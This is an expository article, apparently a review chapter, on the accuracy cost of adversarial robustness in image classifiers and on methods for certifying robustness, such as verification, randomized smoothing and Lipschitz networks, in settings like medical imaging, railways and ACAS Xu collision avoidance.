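Many labels in safety-critical tasks divide a continuous quantity into ranges. For example, doctors classify breast tumours up to 20 millimetres across as T1 and those over 20 and up to 50 millimetres as T2. Scans of tumours just below and just above 20 millimetres can be almost identical, so no positive distance r separates the two classes.

Classes that touch limit robust accuracy, but they don't by themselves force a trade-off with clean accuracy. Suppose tumour sizes are spread evenly from 10 to 30 millimetres, and an attacker can make any tumour look up to half a millimetre larger or smaller. A classifier with its cut-off at 20 millimetres labels every unaltered scan correctly and fails under attack only between 19.5 and 20.5 millimetres, which is 5% of cases. No classifier can do better, because each tumour between 19 and 20 millimetres has a counterpart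 in the other class that is a millimetre larger, and an attacker can make the two look the same size. The best robust accuracy is therefore 95%, and reaching it doesn't reduce clean accuracy.

*The Effect of Intrinsic Dataset Properties on Generalization* (2024) comes closest to measuring class separation in medical images. It compares datasets by their "label sharpness", or how abruptly labels change as images change. If two classes have the labels 0 and 1, the sharpest change per unit of distance is one divided by the gap between them, so a sharper dataset has a smaller gap. Medical datasets were typically sharper than collections of ordinary photographs, and networks trained on sharper datasets tended to be more vulnerable to a one-step attack. This suggests that the gaps measured on benchmark photographs are larger than those in medical images, but it does not establish that any medical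 gap is smaller than the changes an attacker can make.

Some records contain too little information to separate the classes. For example, two patients may have the same age, blood pressure and test results, but only one later falls ill. *Connecting Interpretability and Robustness in Decision Trees through Separation* (2021) checked 13 tabular datasets and found nearly identical examples with different labels in five. The other eight passed the test for separation, but it required an r of only 0.00001, which rules out little more than duplicates. In six of the 13, the researchers had to remove more than a tenth of the examples before a linear classifier could separate the rest. The most encouraging theory about learning robustly from few examples assumes that a linear classifier can separate the classes completely.

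In railway obstacle detection, the classes also lie on a continuum. A person far ahead on the line covers a tiny fraction of a pixel, and that fraction grows as the train approaches, so "clear track" and "obstacle" touch at the limit of what the camera can resolve. A fast train can't always wait for a better view, because it may need more than a kilometre to stop, whereas a car approaching a speed-limit sign usually can.

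In ACAS Xu, an aircraft collision-avoidance system, the classes border each other because of how the system chooses advisories. It scores each possible advisory, such as a weak or a strong left turn, and issues the one with the lowest score, which is the best. As the other aircraft's distance or bearing changes, the lowest score passes from one advisory to another, with no impossible positions in between. A network that gives more than one advisory therefore can't keep its output constant around every position. But where two advisories tie, it makes little difference by these scores which one the pilot gets. An engineer can instead require proof that the network never gives a particular wrong advisory in a region well away from such ties.

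## What robustness costs in accuracy today

An engineer has to choose among networks that have already been trained, whatever the separation between classes allows in principle. These networks used to be hard to compare, because robust accuracy depends on the attack and each paper on a defence used its own. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) introduced a public leaderboard that tests every model in the same way.

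### One test for every model

The leaderboard uses fixed threat models in which the attacker knows the whole network. The attacker can change an image within an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255 or an ℓ2 radius of 0.5 on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and within an ℓ∞ radius of 4/255 on ImageNet. Croce and colleagues exclude networks that have zero gradients, behave randomly, or solve an optimization problem each time they classify an image. Athalye and colleagues had found that such designs often hinder attacks without removing the adversarial examples.

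The robustness scores come from AutoAttack, a set of attacks that need no tuning, which Croce and Hein (2020) introduced in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*. They traced many inflated robustness claims to two features of the projected gradient descent attack. Experimenters had to pick its step size by hand, and its usual loss barely changes once a network puts nearly all its confidence in one label. The gradient then becomes so small that the computer rounds it to zero, which leaves the attack with no direction to follow. Multiplying all of a network's output scores by 1,000 has this effect without changing any of its answers, so a developer can cause it by accident.

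AutoAttack runs four attacks in turn, each on the images that survived the ones before:

- The first is projected gradient descent with steps that shrink when progress stalls.
- The second replaces the usual loss with a ratio of differences between scores, so multiplying all the scores by a constant has no effect.
- The third looks for the smallest change that alters the label, instead of the most harmful change within a fixed distance.
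- The fourth ignores gradients and uses only the network's outputs, so hiding the gradient does not stop it.

AutoAttack counts a network as robust on an image only if all four of its attacks fail. When Croce and Hein used it to retest more than 50 published models, 13 lost over ten percentage points of robust accuracy. They proposed it as a minimum test for new defences, not as the strongest attack possible, so the leaderboard also records any lower robust accuracy found with another attack.

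In April 2026, the highest AutoAttack score on RobustBench's CIFAR-10 leaderboard was 75.28%, for a network with 93.60% clean accuracy. This network builds on an existing one with 73.71% robust accuracy by adding a step called MeanSparse, which suppresses small variations in the network's internal features. An attack tailored to that step reduces the score to 73.10%, slightly below the original network's.

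### Robust models beside ordinary ones

A clean accuracy of 93.60% is hard to interpret without knowing what an ordinary network would achieve. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) therefore compares 186 robust models from the leaderboard with ordinary ones. The gaps below are average losses of clean accuracy, in percentage points.

| Task | Robust models | Gap to same or similar architecture | Gap to same architecture only | Gap to best ordinary model |
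|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 98 | 7.6 | 7.9 | 12.0 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 0.5 | 20 | 3.5 | 4.0 | 7.7 |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 38 | 17.5 | 14.0 | 29.5 |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ 4/255 | 30 | 8.5 | 8.5 | 17.9 |

The accuracy gap between a robust model and the best ordinary model reflects both the accuracy lost to robustness and the benefits of newer designs, so the matched comparisons are more informative. But 94 of the 184 matches are approximate, because nobody had published a result for an ordinary model with exactly the same network. For example, many of the strongest robust models use WideResNet-70-16, and Bunzel compared them with an ordinary WideResNet-40-8, a much smaller network that scores 95.34% on CIFAR-10.

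The CIFAR-100 average of 17.5 points is probably too high. Bunzel puts the most robust CIFAR-100 model, with 75.13% clean accuracy, 20.21 points below its ordinary match. The match must have scored 95.34%, which is WideResNet-40-8's accuracy on CIFAR-10, a much easier task with a tenth of the classes. An ordinary WideResNet-28-10 scores 80.75% on CIFAR-100, only 5.6 points more than the most robust model. The largest gap in the CIFAR-100 comparison, 34.48 points, is consistent with the same mistake. The average of 14.0 points for exact matches avoids the problem, but it comes from just ten models.

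All these averages include old and failed defences. The CIFAR-10 models date from 2018 to 2024, and four of the 98 have a robust accuracy below 2%. One of those four lost the least clean accuracy among the exact matches, 2.2 points, but gained almost no robustness.

Recent robust models lose less clean accuracy than earlier ones. The ten most robust CIFAR-10 models average 93.65% clean accuracy, compared with 99.5% for the best ordinary model. RobustBench lists an ordinary WideResNet-28-10, a widely used architecture, with 94.78% clean and 0% robust accuracy. The most robust version has 67.73% robust accuracy and 92.16% clean accuracy, 2.6 points below the ordinary network. This comparison favors the robust network, though, because its developers trained it on 20 million extra images from a generative model, which would probably have helped an ordinary network too.

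### Larger networks and more images

Bunzel's comparison does not include some of the strongest models. In *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, Wu, Song and colleagues trained transformers, which divide an image into patches and learn how the patches relate. Their largest network, published in 2025, reached 95.76% clean and about 75% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-100 it reached 82.45% clean and 44.07% robust accuracy, compared with 75.22% and 42.66% for the top network on RobustBench's CIFAR-100 leaderboard.

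Extra training data improved both clean and robust accuracy. A smaller transformer trained only on CIFAR-10's own images had 77.16% clean accuracy and 56.85% robust accuracy under a 40-step attack. When generated images made up 90% of its training data, those figures rose to 94.40% and 73.77%. This fits Prach and Lampert's finding that more data improves certified robustness.

Wu and colleagues also varied β, the weight in TRADES that is meant to increase robustness at the expense of accuracy. Raising it from 3 to 6 lowered clean accuracy from 94.35% to 93.07% and robust accuracy slightly, from 71.31% to 70.69%. In the original TRADES experiments, raising β from 0.1 to 5 had nearly doubled robust accuracy. Raising β therefore improves robustness over only part of its range, and a developer who sets it too high can reduce both measures.

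In *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) trained a network with a billion weights on more than a billion captioned images from the web. To reduce the computation, they did most of the training on small images with two-step attacks, then finished briefly on larger images with three-step attacks. The network reached 83.9% clean and 71.0% robust accuracy on ImageNet at 4/255, compared with 78.80% and 62.12% for the most robust ImageNet model in Bunzel's comparison. Clean and robust accuracy both kept rising as the networks and datasets grew, with no sign of levelling off.

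### A forecast of the ceiling

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, tried to predict how far such growth can go on CIFAR-10. They trained WideResNets with 6 to 316 million weights on 5 to 100 million generated images, then fitted a formula to the results:

loss = A/N^α + B/D^β + E.

N is the number of weights and D the number of training images. The first two terms shrink as the network and dataset grow, but E stays the same. (The exponent β is unrelated to the TRADES weight of the same name.) The other constants come from the fit, and some depend on how realistic the generated images are.

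The fitted formula implies that robust accuracy will level off near 90%, even with unlimited data of perfect quality. Bartoldson and colleagues put human performance at about the same level and estimated that training a network to reach it would take roughly 10³⁰ arithmetic operations. That training would last about 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest chips then available.

The forecast extrapolates far beyond the evidence. Training their best network, the one with 73.71% robust accuracy, took somewhat more than 10²¹ operations, so 10³⁰ is hundreds of millions of times as many. The formula also describes only one family of networks and one training method. Wu and colleagues have since beaten that network by about 1.3 points using a different architecture and a sixth as many distinct generated images, which suggests that better designs could considerably lower the 10³⁰ estimate. Their result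 doesn't test the predicted ceiling, because the best robust accuracy is still about 15 points below it. The ImageNet results don't test it either, since they concern different images and a smaller radius.

### When the altered image no longer fits its label

Bartoldson and colleagues found that people also misclassify many of the altered images that fooled their best network, which may be one reason for a ceiling on accuracy under attack. The network had misclassified 2,629 of the 10,000 images in the attacked test set. Three members of the research team classified the altered versions of those images and then the originals, and on average they got about 64% of the altered ones right. If they also got every image right that the network did, their accuracy on the whole attacked test set would be 90.46%.

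The estimate that about 10% of attacked images no longer fit their labels is based on this, but the direct count is lower. The researchers had GPT-4 classify the images as well. They called an image valid if at least two of the four classifiers labelled it correctly, or if one person labelled it correctly with high confidence. By that rule, 727 images (7.3% of the test set) were invalid. In 39% of those, most of the people and the network made the same mistake, such as seeing a different animal. In the others, the labelled object had become hard to make out.

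These figures are rough because there were only three raters, all from the research team. The raters also got more than a tenth of the same 2,629 images wrong before any attack, and those errors account for at least 3 of the 9.5 points of human error. On the other hand, the attack was aimed at the network, and people might do worse against one aimed at them.

The result can be reconciled with Yang and colleagues' finding that the closest CIFAR-10 images of different classes are 0.212 apart, nearly seven times the attacker's radius. They measured only distances between unaltered photographs, and an attacker can alter a photograph of a horse to look like a dog even if no photograph of a dog is near the original.

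Whether the classes are separated then depends on what they contain. If they contain only photographs, the altered horse belongs to neither class. The classifier in Yang and colleagues' proof labels it a horse, and the benchmark counts that as correct. If the dog class contains every image that people would call a dog, the altered horse belongs to it and lies within 8/255 of a horse, so the classes are too close for the proof to apply at that radius. This distinction doesn't matter for most CIFAR-10 images, because people still recognize the original object after the image is altered.

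This kind of ceiling limits robust accuracy but does not force any loss of clean accuracy, as with tumours close to the 20-millimetre cut-off. Bartoldson and colleagues propose removing the invalid images from the benchmark, which raises their network's robust accuracy from 73.71% to 79.49% and the estimate for people from 90.46% to 96.46%.

A network that matched people's score might still make different mistakes. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) generated 1,008 images on which two robust ImageNet networks disagreed, and asked 60 people to choose between the two labels. The four networks used to make the images agreed with people about half the time, but this result is uninformative because whenever a person sided with one network of a pair, the other was wrong by design. Better evidence comes from 17 other robust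 networks, which agreed with individual participants 67.3% of the time, while participants agreed with one another 81.3% of the time. High robust accuracy does not guarantee that a network's errors will make sense to people, which is what Lefebvre Renard and colleagues wanted from a railway system.

### When the cost is worth paying

Suppose that a share p of all inputs comes from an attacker, and that an error on one of those costs c times as much as an ordinary error. A robust network then does less harm overall than an ordinary one when

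p / (1 − p) > clean accuracy lost / (c × robust accuracy gained).

The best ordinary CIFAR-10 model has 99.5% clean accuracy and, like other undefended networks, presumably about 0% robust accuracy. The MeanSparse network has 93.6% clean accuracy and 75.28% robust accuracy, so switching to it loses 5.9 points of clean accuracy and gains 75.28 points of robust accuracy. If all errors are equally serious, the robust network makes fewer errors only when the ratio of attacked to unattacked inputs exceeds 5.9/75.28, or 0.078, which means that more than about 7.3% of inputs are attacked. With 730 attacks among 10,000 inputs, each network makes about 775 errors.

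If an error under attack costs 100 times as much, the threshold falls to about 0.08%, or one input in 1,280. The same calculation for other pairs of models, again assuming that the ordinary one has no robustness, gives:

| Robust model | Ordinary model | Clean points lost | Robust points gained | Threshold, equal costs | Threshold, attack errors cost 100 times as much |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, MeanSparse | Best ordinary | 5.9 | 75.3 | 7.3% | 0.08% |
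| CIFAR-10, Wu and colleagues | Best ordinary | 3.7 | 75.0 | 4.8% | 0.05% |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-28-10 | Same architecture | 2.6 | 67.7 | 3.7% | 0.04% |
| CIFAR-100, Wu and colleagues | Best ordinary | 13.6 | 44.1 | 23.6% | 0.31% |
| ImageNet, billion-weight network | Best ordinary | 7.1 | 71.0 | 9.1% | 0.10% |

For a camera that classifies ten frames a second, one input in 1,280 is about three seconds of attack per hour of driving. The real share must be far smaller, since nobody has confirmed a malicious attack of this kind on the road. If it were one frame in a million, an error under attack would have to do about 78,000 times as much harm as an ordinary error to justify the lost accuracy. The ratio could be that high, because most single-frame errors do no harm, while an attacker can choose the moment and make the error last. But some ordinary errors also kill people, and nobody has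 measured the ratio for a real car.

The case for robustness is easier to make for an insurer that uses a classifier's output to decide which claims to pay. The people who submit the scans can profit from altering them, and one altered scan in 1,280 would be a modest rate of fraud.

The calculation favours the robust network because it assumes that attackers stay within the radius and can't choose which inputs to alter. Stickers and printed signs exceed the radius, and some attackers can choose their inputs. The MeanSparse network fails on about a quarter of attacked images, so a dishonest doctor with five suitable scans would have roughly a 76% chance of fooling it with at least one, if the scans fail independently. Using the lower robust accuracy of 73.10% matters much less, since it raises the first threshold only from 7.3% to 7.5%. However, the robust network may discourage some attackers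 from trying because it is harder to fool, which counts in its favour.

A designer can sometimes reduce the loss of clean accuracy by combining an accurate network with a robust one. On RobustBench's CIFAR-100 leaderboard, one such combination, MixedNUTS, has 83.08% clean and 41.80% robust accuracy. Its clean accuracy is almost eight points higher than that of the leaderboard's top single network, and its robust accuracy is less than one point lower.

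### Whether better training could close the gap

Researchers who call the trade-off inherent can cite its persistence. Bunzel matched 184 robust models with ordinary ones, and only two of the robust models were more accurate than their counterparts, both by 0.4 points or less. But Yang and colleagues hold that current training methods generalize badly, so they would expect a gap too. Its existence therefore doesn't show which view is right.

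On RobustBench, the CIFAR-10 network that Mądry and colleagues trained has 87.14% clean and 44.04% robust accuracy. The transformer that Wu and colleagues trained has almost 9 points more clean accuracy and 31 points more robust accuracy. Much of the accuracy that robust networks lost in 2018 was therefore due to the networks, data and training of the time rather than an inherent limit, and the same could be true of the loss measured today.

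That history does not show that the remaining gap will close, because ordinary networks also improve with more data and better designs, and published comparisons rarely give both kinds of network the same data and designs. Bunzel suggests evaluating them under a single protocol. A stronger test would be to train an ordinary and a robust version of one architecture on the same images, then repeat this with ever larger datasets. If the gap shrank towards zero, the result would support Yang and colleagues, while a gap that settled at a few points would suggest either an inherent trade-off or a fault in adversarial training that more data cannot fix.

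Under the EU's AI Act, a provider may have to justify its balance between accuracy and robustness before anyone has run that test. The average accuracy loss of 7.6 points on CIFAR-10 would be a poor justification for a fragile model, because the average includes defences from 2018 and some that never worked. The law refers to the state of the art, so the fairer comparison is with the best robust model the provider could have trained for its own task.

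## Can robustness be proved before a system is used?

A failed attack doesn't rule out a better attack, so a regulator who wants certainty has to ask for a proof. Researchers have three main ways to produce such a proof. Formal verification analyses a finished network, randomized smoothing replaces a classifier's answer with a vote over noisy copies of the input, and Lipschitz-bounded networks have a known limit on how fast their scores can change as the input changes.

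How much can be proved before a system is used depends on the claim. A rule such as "if another aircraft is close on the left, never advise a left turn" covers every input the system could receive, so a proof of it will still apply in service. But the claim that "the label stays the same within ε of this image" is about a single image, and the images the system must classify in service aren't available beforehand. Proofs about test images can be used to estimate how often that claim will hold in service, just as test accuracy is used to estimate later accuracy.

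### Bounds and cases

A verifier takes a network, a set of allowed inputs and a property, and tries to prove that every allowed input has the property. For robustness, the allowed inputs are all images within ε of an original, and the property is that the correct label keeps the highest score.

The simplest method passes ranges of values through the network, layer by layer. Suppose a tiny network has one input, x, which an attacker can set anywhere from −1 to 1. Two ReLUs, the units that replace negative values with zero, compute

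a = max(0, x) and b = max(0, −x),

and cat's lead over dog is 1.5 − a − b. Both a and b lie between 0 and 1, so the lead is at least 1.5 − 1 − 1 = −0.5. That bound leaves open the possibility that dog wins. It is too pessimistic, because a and b can't both be 1 at once.

Splitting the problem into cases avoids the overly pessimistic bound. If x is positive, b is 0 and a is at most 1, so the lead is at least 0.5. If x is negative, a is 0 and the lead is again at least 0.5. The two cases cover every allowed input, so the label can't change.

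Proving robustness can require checking a very large number of cases. Each ReLU that could be either on or off may double the number, so 300 such units could require about 10⁹⁰ cases. As Brau and colleagues explain, the verification problem is NP-complete for ReLU networks, which means no known method avoids this kind of growth in the worst case.

Better bounds can make most of the splitting unnecessary. When x is between −1 and 1, a is at most (x + 1)/2 and b is at most (1 − x)/2. These limits add up to 1, which proves without any splitting that the lead is at least 0.5. The leading verifier, α,β-CROWN, computes straight-line limits like these for every layer on a graphics processor, adjusts their slopes to tighten them, and splits cases only where the limits are still too loose.

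### A vote among noisy copies

Randomized smoothing treats the network as a black box. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, made many copies of an image, added random bell-curve noise to every pixel value, classified each copy and returned the most common label. If that label wins a share p of all possible noisy copies, and p is more than half, the vote can't change within an ℓ2 radius of

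σ · Φ⁻¹(p),

where σ is the standard deviation of the noise and Φ⁻¹ again turns a probability into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve.

The guarantee holds because moving the image a small distance moves the whole cloud of noisy copies by the same distance. The new cloud largely overlaps the old one, so the vote shares change only gradually, however erratic the underlying network is. Cohen and colleagues also proved that the radius is tight, meaning that no larger radius can be guaranteed without knowing more about the network.

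Suppose σ is 0.5 and the network labels 8,500 of 10,000 noisy copies "cat". Those copies are only a sample, so the true share could be lower, but we can be 99.9% confident that it is at least about 83.9%. That gives a radius of just under 0.5.

The remaining 0.1% chance of error can be made much smaller with only a modest reduction in the radius, which matters for a railway function whose dangerous failures must occur less than once in 10⁸ hours. If 100,000 copies all get the same label, the radius is about 3.8σ at 99.9% confidence. Lowering the chance of error to 3 × 10⁻¹³, the rate that the railway example required per frame, reduces the radius only to about 3.4σ. Computation is the bigger obstacle, since a camera taking ten frames a second would need a million classifications a second.

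The network also has to recognise objects through the noise, which lowers its accuracy on clean inputs. According to *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022), Gaussian noise gives only ℓ2 guarantees. Other kinds of noise can certify regions of other shapes.

Smoothing was the first method to certify networks on ImageNet. Cohen and colleagues reached 49% certified accuracy on it at an ℓ2 radius of 0.5. In 2022, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues raised this to 71% by using a separate model to remove the noise from each noisy copy before classifying it.

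### A radius from a single pass

A Lipschitz-bounded network gives a radius with every answer and has to run only once to do so. Its designers limit the Lipschitz constant of each layer and multiply these limits to bound the constant of the whole network. If no layer can increase the distance between two inputs, neither can the whole network, so its constant is at most 1.

Suppose such a network gives an image a score of 0.9 for "cat" and 0.6 for "dog", its closest rival, so the margin is 0.3. An attacker has to make the two scores tie. The cheapest way is to lower cat by 0.15 and raise dog by 0.15, which moves the list of scores by an ℓ2 distance of

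√(0.15² + 0.15²) = 0.3/√2 ≈ 0.21.

Since the constant is 1, the image has to move at least that far too. For a network with constant L, the certified ℓ2 radius is

margin / (L√2).

Researchers commonly test at a radius of 36/255, or about 0.14, so this image passes. If the network's Lipschitz constant were 2, the radius would be 0.11 and the image would fail. Szegedy and colleagues' layer-by-layer figures give a bound of roughly 790,000 for an ordinary network, which would reduce the radius to less than a millionth. A designer therefore has to control the constant during training, because measuring it afterwards usually gives a certified radius too small to be useful.

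Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) built most of their network, *LipNeXt*, from orthogonal matrices, which rotate or reflect a list of numbers without changing its length. Earlier designers had also used such matrices, but keeping them orthogonal during training took so much computation that the networks stayed small. Hu and colleagues update the matrices so that they stay very nearly orthogonal, and correct the accumulated rounding error once per pass through the data. To combine information from neighbouring parts of an image, they shift some of the values sideways or up and down, which also leaves distances unchanged. They trained networks with up to two billion weights.

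### Certified accuracy in 2026

Certified accuracy is the share of test images that a network classifies correctly and for which its robustness is proved at the stated radius. The first five rows below are LipNeXt networks. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) is the source for the last three, and describes networks trained to be easy to verify and then checked with α,β-CROWN for up to 1,000 seconds per image.

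| Dataset | Radius | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ2, 36/255 | 92.7% | 81.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ2, 108/255 | 92.7% | 55.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | ℓ2, 36/255 | 63.6% | 55.2% |
| ImageNet | ℓ2, 36/255 | 57.0% | 41.2% |
| ImageNet | ℓ2, 1 | 41.0% | 22.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞, 2/255 | 83.5% | 66.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 57.2% | 35.5% |
| Tiny ImageNet | ℓ∞, 1/255 | 41.9% | 28.4% |

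The best CIFAR-10 result is less impressive given how small the radius is. An attacker who spreads an ℓ2 change of 36/255 evenly over a CIFAR-10 image can alter each value by only 0.65 of a level on the 256-level scale. On an ImageNet photograph in the common format, the same distance allows less than a tenth of a level per value. The attacker could instead change a single value by 36 levels, but a sticker would far exceed the radius.

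At 8/255, the certified figure of 35.5% is less than half the score of about 75% that the best adversarially trained networks achieve under attack. Little of this gap comes from the verifier failing to find proofs that exist, because α,β-CROWN left only 1.34% of the images undecided. The network's true robust accuracy is therefore between 35.5% and 36.8%, much lower than the others' appears to be. Its developers trained it partly on the pessimistic ranges that a verifier computes, which makes proofs easier to find but makes the network less accurate. The networks that score 75% are much larger, and nobody has proved how robust they are.

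More data and larger networks also improve certified accuracy. Training on extra images from a generative model raised a LipNeXt network's certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 73.2% to 79.2% at radius 36/255, and a larger network reached 81.7%. When Hu and colleagues made a network four times as wide, its certified accuracy at radius 1 on a 400-class subset of ImageNet rose from 22.9% to 30.0%.

### What can be proved about collision avoidance

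ACAS Xu is the standard example of a safety-critical system suited to proof. Its small networks would replace lookup tables that originally took up hundreds of gigabytes. Engineers shrank the table for horizontal manoeuvres by a factor of about 180, but it still exceeds 2 gigabytes, and a current flight management computer has about 512 megabytes of memory. The networks need far less space, but a wrong answer from them could turn an aircraft towards the one it should avoid.

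In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) examined 45 prototype networks, each with five inputs and 300 ReLUs in six layers. They wrote ten properties that the networks' advice should satisfy. Under one, "clear of conflict" must not get the best score if the other aircraft is straight ahead and coming closer. Another requires a strong right turn when an aircraft is near and approaching from the left.

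One verification program checks a property by searching for an input that violates it. It writes the network as linear equations plus one rule per ReLU, then applies the simplex algorithm, a standard method for solving systems of linear constraints. *Conv-Reluplex* (2026) explains that the program temporarily lets a ReLU's input and output violate its rule, repairs them as it goes, and splits the problem into cases only when it has to. If no solution exists, the property holds for every input in the region it covers, including those between test points.

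The program handled networks ten times larger than earlier methods could, but some checks took days and others never finished. In the 2026 competition, three verifiers settled all 186 standard ACAS Xu queries within a limit of 116 seconds per query. They proved 139 and refuted the other 47 by finding an input that makes the network break the rule. An engineer can use such an input to correct the network or restrict its use.

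However, a network could satisfy all ten properties and still give a pilot poor advice in a situation that none of them covers. Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026) therefore set out to guarantee agreement with the whole table in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*.

They worked with simplified open-source systems for horizontal and vertical avoidance. They compared each network with the original table at every grid point and stored the points where the network was wrong in a small second table, the safety net. In operation, the software rounds the aircraft's situation to the nearest grid point and checks the safety net first. If the point is there, the software returns the stored advice. Otherwise it uses the network's advice, which is known to be right at that point.

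The horizontal system has 40 networks, each with three inputs and 53,792 grid points. The networks were right at 99.65% of the points, and together with their safety net of stored corrections they occupy 4.76 MiB. The vertical system has nine networks, each with four inputs and about four million grid points. They were right at 97.77% of the points, but the stored corrections bring the total to 222.83 MiB. Either system answers in under a tenth of a millisecond, while the aircraft needs an answer about once a second.

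A poor network makes the safety net larger but not less reliable, so Christensen and colleagues argue that the design meets the European aviation regulator's verification objectives whatever network an engineer chooses. The "100% correct" guarantee applies only at the grid points, and the horizontal grid has only 41 values for each angle, or one every 9 degrees if they are evenly spaced. The original system interpolates between its grid points, so its advice may differ from that of a system that rounds. Another group, working on an earlier safety net, proved agreement over continuous regions, but only for one pair of aircraft speeds and the moment of closest approach.

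The experiment also doesn't show that safety nets save memory. Christensen and colleagues compare their totals with the 4 GiB that a full table needs, but their simplified systems cover far fewer situations. Storing one byte of advice for each of their grid points would take about 2 MiB for the horizontal system and 35 MiB for the vertical one, less than the safety nets take. Any saving would have to come at full scale, where they estimate about 1.2 billion situations for each part of ACAS Xu.

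Agreement with the table also doesn't protect against false inputs. If someone broadcasts a false position for another aircraft, the system will give the correct advice for that false position.

### Why a camera network is harder

ACAS Xu's inputs are physical quantities, so an engineer can describe "close on the left" as a range of distances and angles. Nobody can write down all the pixel values that would show "a pedestrian in the rain", so the properties checked for a network that processes camera images usually cover only small changes to a single photograph.

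Having few inputs also makes the search manageable. A verifier that splits the range of each of five inputs in half has 32 smaller boxes to check, but doing the same for every value in a CIFAR-10 image would produce about 10⁹²⁵. A complete safety net is infeasible for images because there are about 10⁷³⁹⁸ possible CIFAR-10 images to compare.

The competition results reflect this difference. These are the figures for α,β-CROWN, which won:

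| Task | Input values | Proved | Refuted | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 5 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Safety of simple controllers | 2–6 | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| Aircraft taxiing | 4 | 59 | 1 | 0 |
| CIFAR-100 photographs | 3,072 | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| CIFAR-10, small transformers | 3,072 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Simplified object detector | 8,112 | 66 | 0 | 6 |
| Traffic signs | 2,700–12,288 | 0 | 36 | 9 |

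The people who set the CIFAR tasks removed the easiest ones, so the figures aren't success rates on ordinary images. But none of the 45 traffic-sign queries ended in a proof, even at the smallest radius of one level. In 36 of them, the verifier found an altered image that changed the network's answer, so those failures were due to the networks and not the verifier.

Large networks can sometimes be verified. α,β-CROWN proved all 18 queries about an ImageNet network with 138 million weights, though in some of them the attacker could change only a single pixel. Verifiers can also handle some natural changes. In a test of indoor object recognition, α,β-CROWN proved 93 of 100 queries about tiny camera movements, for instance of a hundredth of a millimetre.

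In the aircraft taxiing task, the controller steers by camera images. To reduce the number of inputs the verifier has to search, researchers attached the controller to a second network that generates those images from just four numbers: the aircraft's position, its heading and two values that represent changes in the surroundings. The resulting proof covers only images that the generator can produce, so its value depends on how closely the generator imitates a real runway camera.

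### What a certificate can leave out

A proof about one network doesn't carry over to another trained in the same way. In *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, Le and Cao (2026) trained ten networks on MNIST that differed only in the random seed, which sets, for example, the starting weights. The networks' accuracies were almost identical, with a standard deviation of 0.057 percentage points. But at an ℓ∞ radius of 0.007, the share of 100 test images for which robustness was proved averaged 54.3%, with a standard deviation of 28.9 points.

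Le and Cao compare this spread with the improvements reported in eleven papers on certified robustness, the largest of which was 9.85 points, and conclude that such improvements are unconvincing. This conclusion is too strong, because they trained their networks in the ordinary way, whereas those papers mostly concern methods designed to make networks certifiable. They also measured at the point where ordinary networks lose their robustness. The average certified share fell from 81.6% at a radius of 0.006 to 22.3% at 0.008, so a slight difference between two networks could change the result greatly. When the task was to detect frost in photographs of the surface of Mars, the spread was at most 11.8 points.

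A manufacturer can't certify one network and then install a retrained version using the same proof. Choosing the random seed with the best score isn't safe either. When Le and Cao split the test images in half, the networks that did well on one half of MNIST also did well on the other, but for the Mars photographs the correlation between the two halves was as low as 0.31.

A certificate can also be valid but irrelevant. In *When Certificates Fail*, Bindra (2026) tested decoders that use the brain's electrical signals to identify which movement a person is imagining. At a perturbation radius of 0.25, an attack reduced one decoder's accuracy by 25.7%, yet its certificate remained valid for all nine people tested.

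The certificate guaranteed only that the scores would move by no more than the Lipschitz constant times the size of the perturbation. That is true of any network with a correctly calculated constant, so the check could never have failed. If the constant is 1,000, a perturbation of 0.25 may move the scores by up to 250, so the certificate can't rule out a changed prediction when the winning score leads by 2. The radius in the cat-and-dog example is different because it takes the margin into account. Bindra acknowledges this distinction, and the result is no evidence against certificates that compare the possible change in scores with the margin. It does show how easily a buyer could accept a certificate without checking what it guarantees.

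Even a proper certificate guarantees only that the network's answer is stable, not that it is correct, which limits the fallback scheme that Lefebvre Renard and colleagues propose for trains. The best LipNeXt network classifies 92.7% of CIFAR-10 images correctly, but only 81.7% are both correct and certified at a radius of 36/255. If railway images were equally difficult, the fallback would have to take over for at least 11% of frames, or about one a second. Some of the 7.3% of images that the network gets wrong could still have a large certified radius, and the system would act on those without warning.

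Finally, verifiers are programs and can be wrong. Eight of the thirteen in the 2026 competition gave at least one incorrect answer or failed to supply a counterexample for a property they had reported as false. α,β-CROWN made one such error, on a test designed to catch them. On the transformer task, a verifier called ACT reported proofs for all 200 queries, while α,β-CROWN proved 123. Nobody knows whether the other 77 properties are true, and ACT gave ten faulty answers on other tasks.

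Rounding is one source of error, because a verifier's calculations may assume exact numbers while the network runs on approximate ones. Le and Cao cite a benchmark designed around this problem, on which 3% of the verdicts were wrong. Ladner and colleagues hope eventually to require each verifier to produce a proof that an independent program can check. It would be sensible for any regulator to require this too.

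### Which systems could meet a proof requirement now

Small networks with a few physical inputs, such as collision-avoidance networks like those for ACAS Xu and controllers for simple machines, could meet a requirement for proof today. Verifiers also settled all 62 queries about networks that estimate the remaining life of an aircraft part. For such systems, a regulator could list the properties that must hold across the whole operating range and require a new proof after every retraining. Where a complete table of correct answers exists, a safety net can guarantee more than a list of properties can, if the regulator also examines what happens between the table's grid points.

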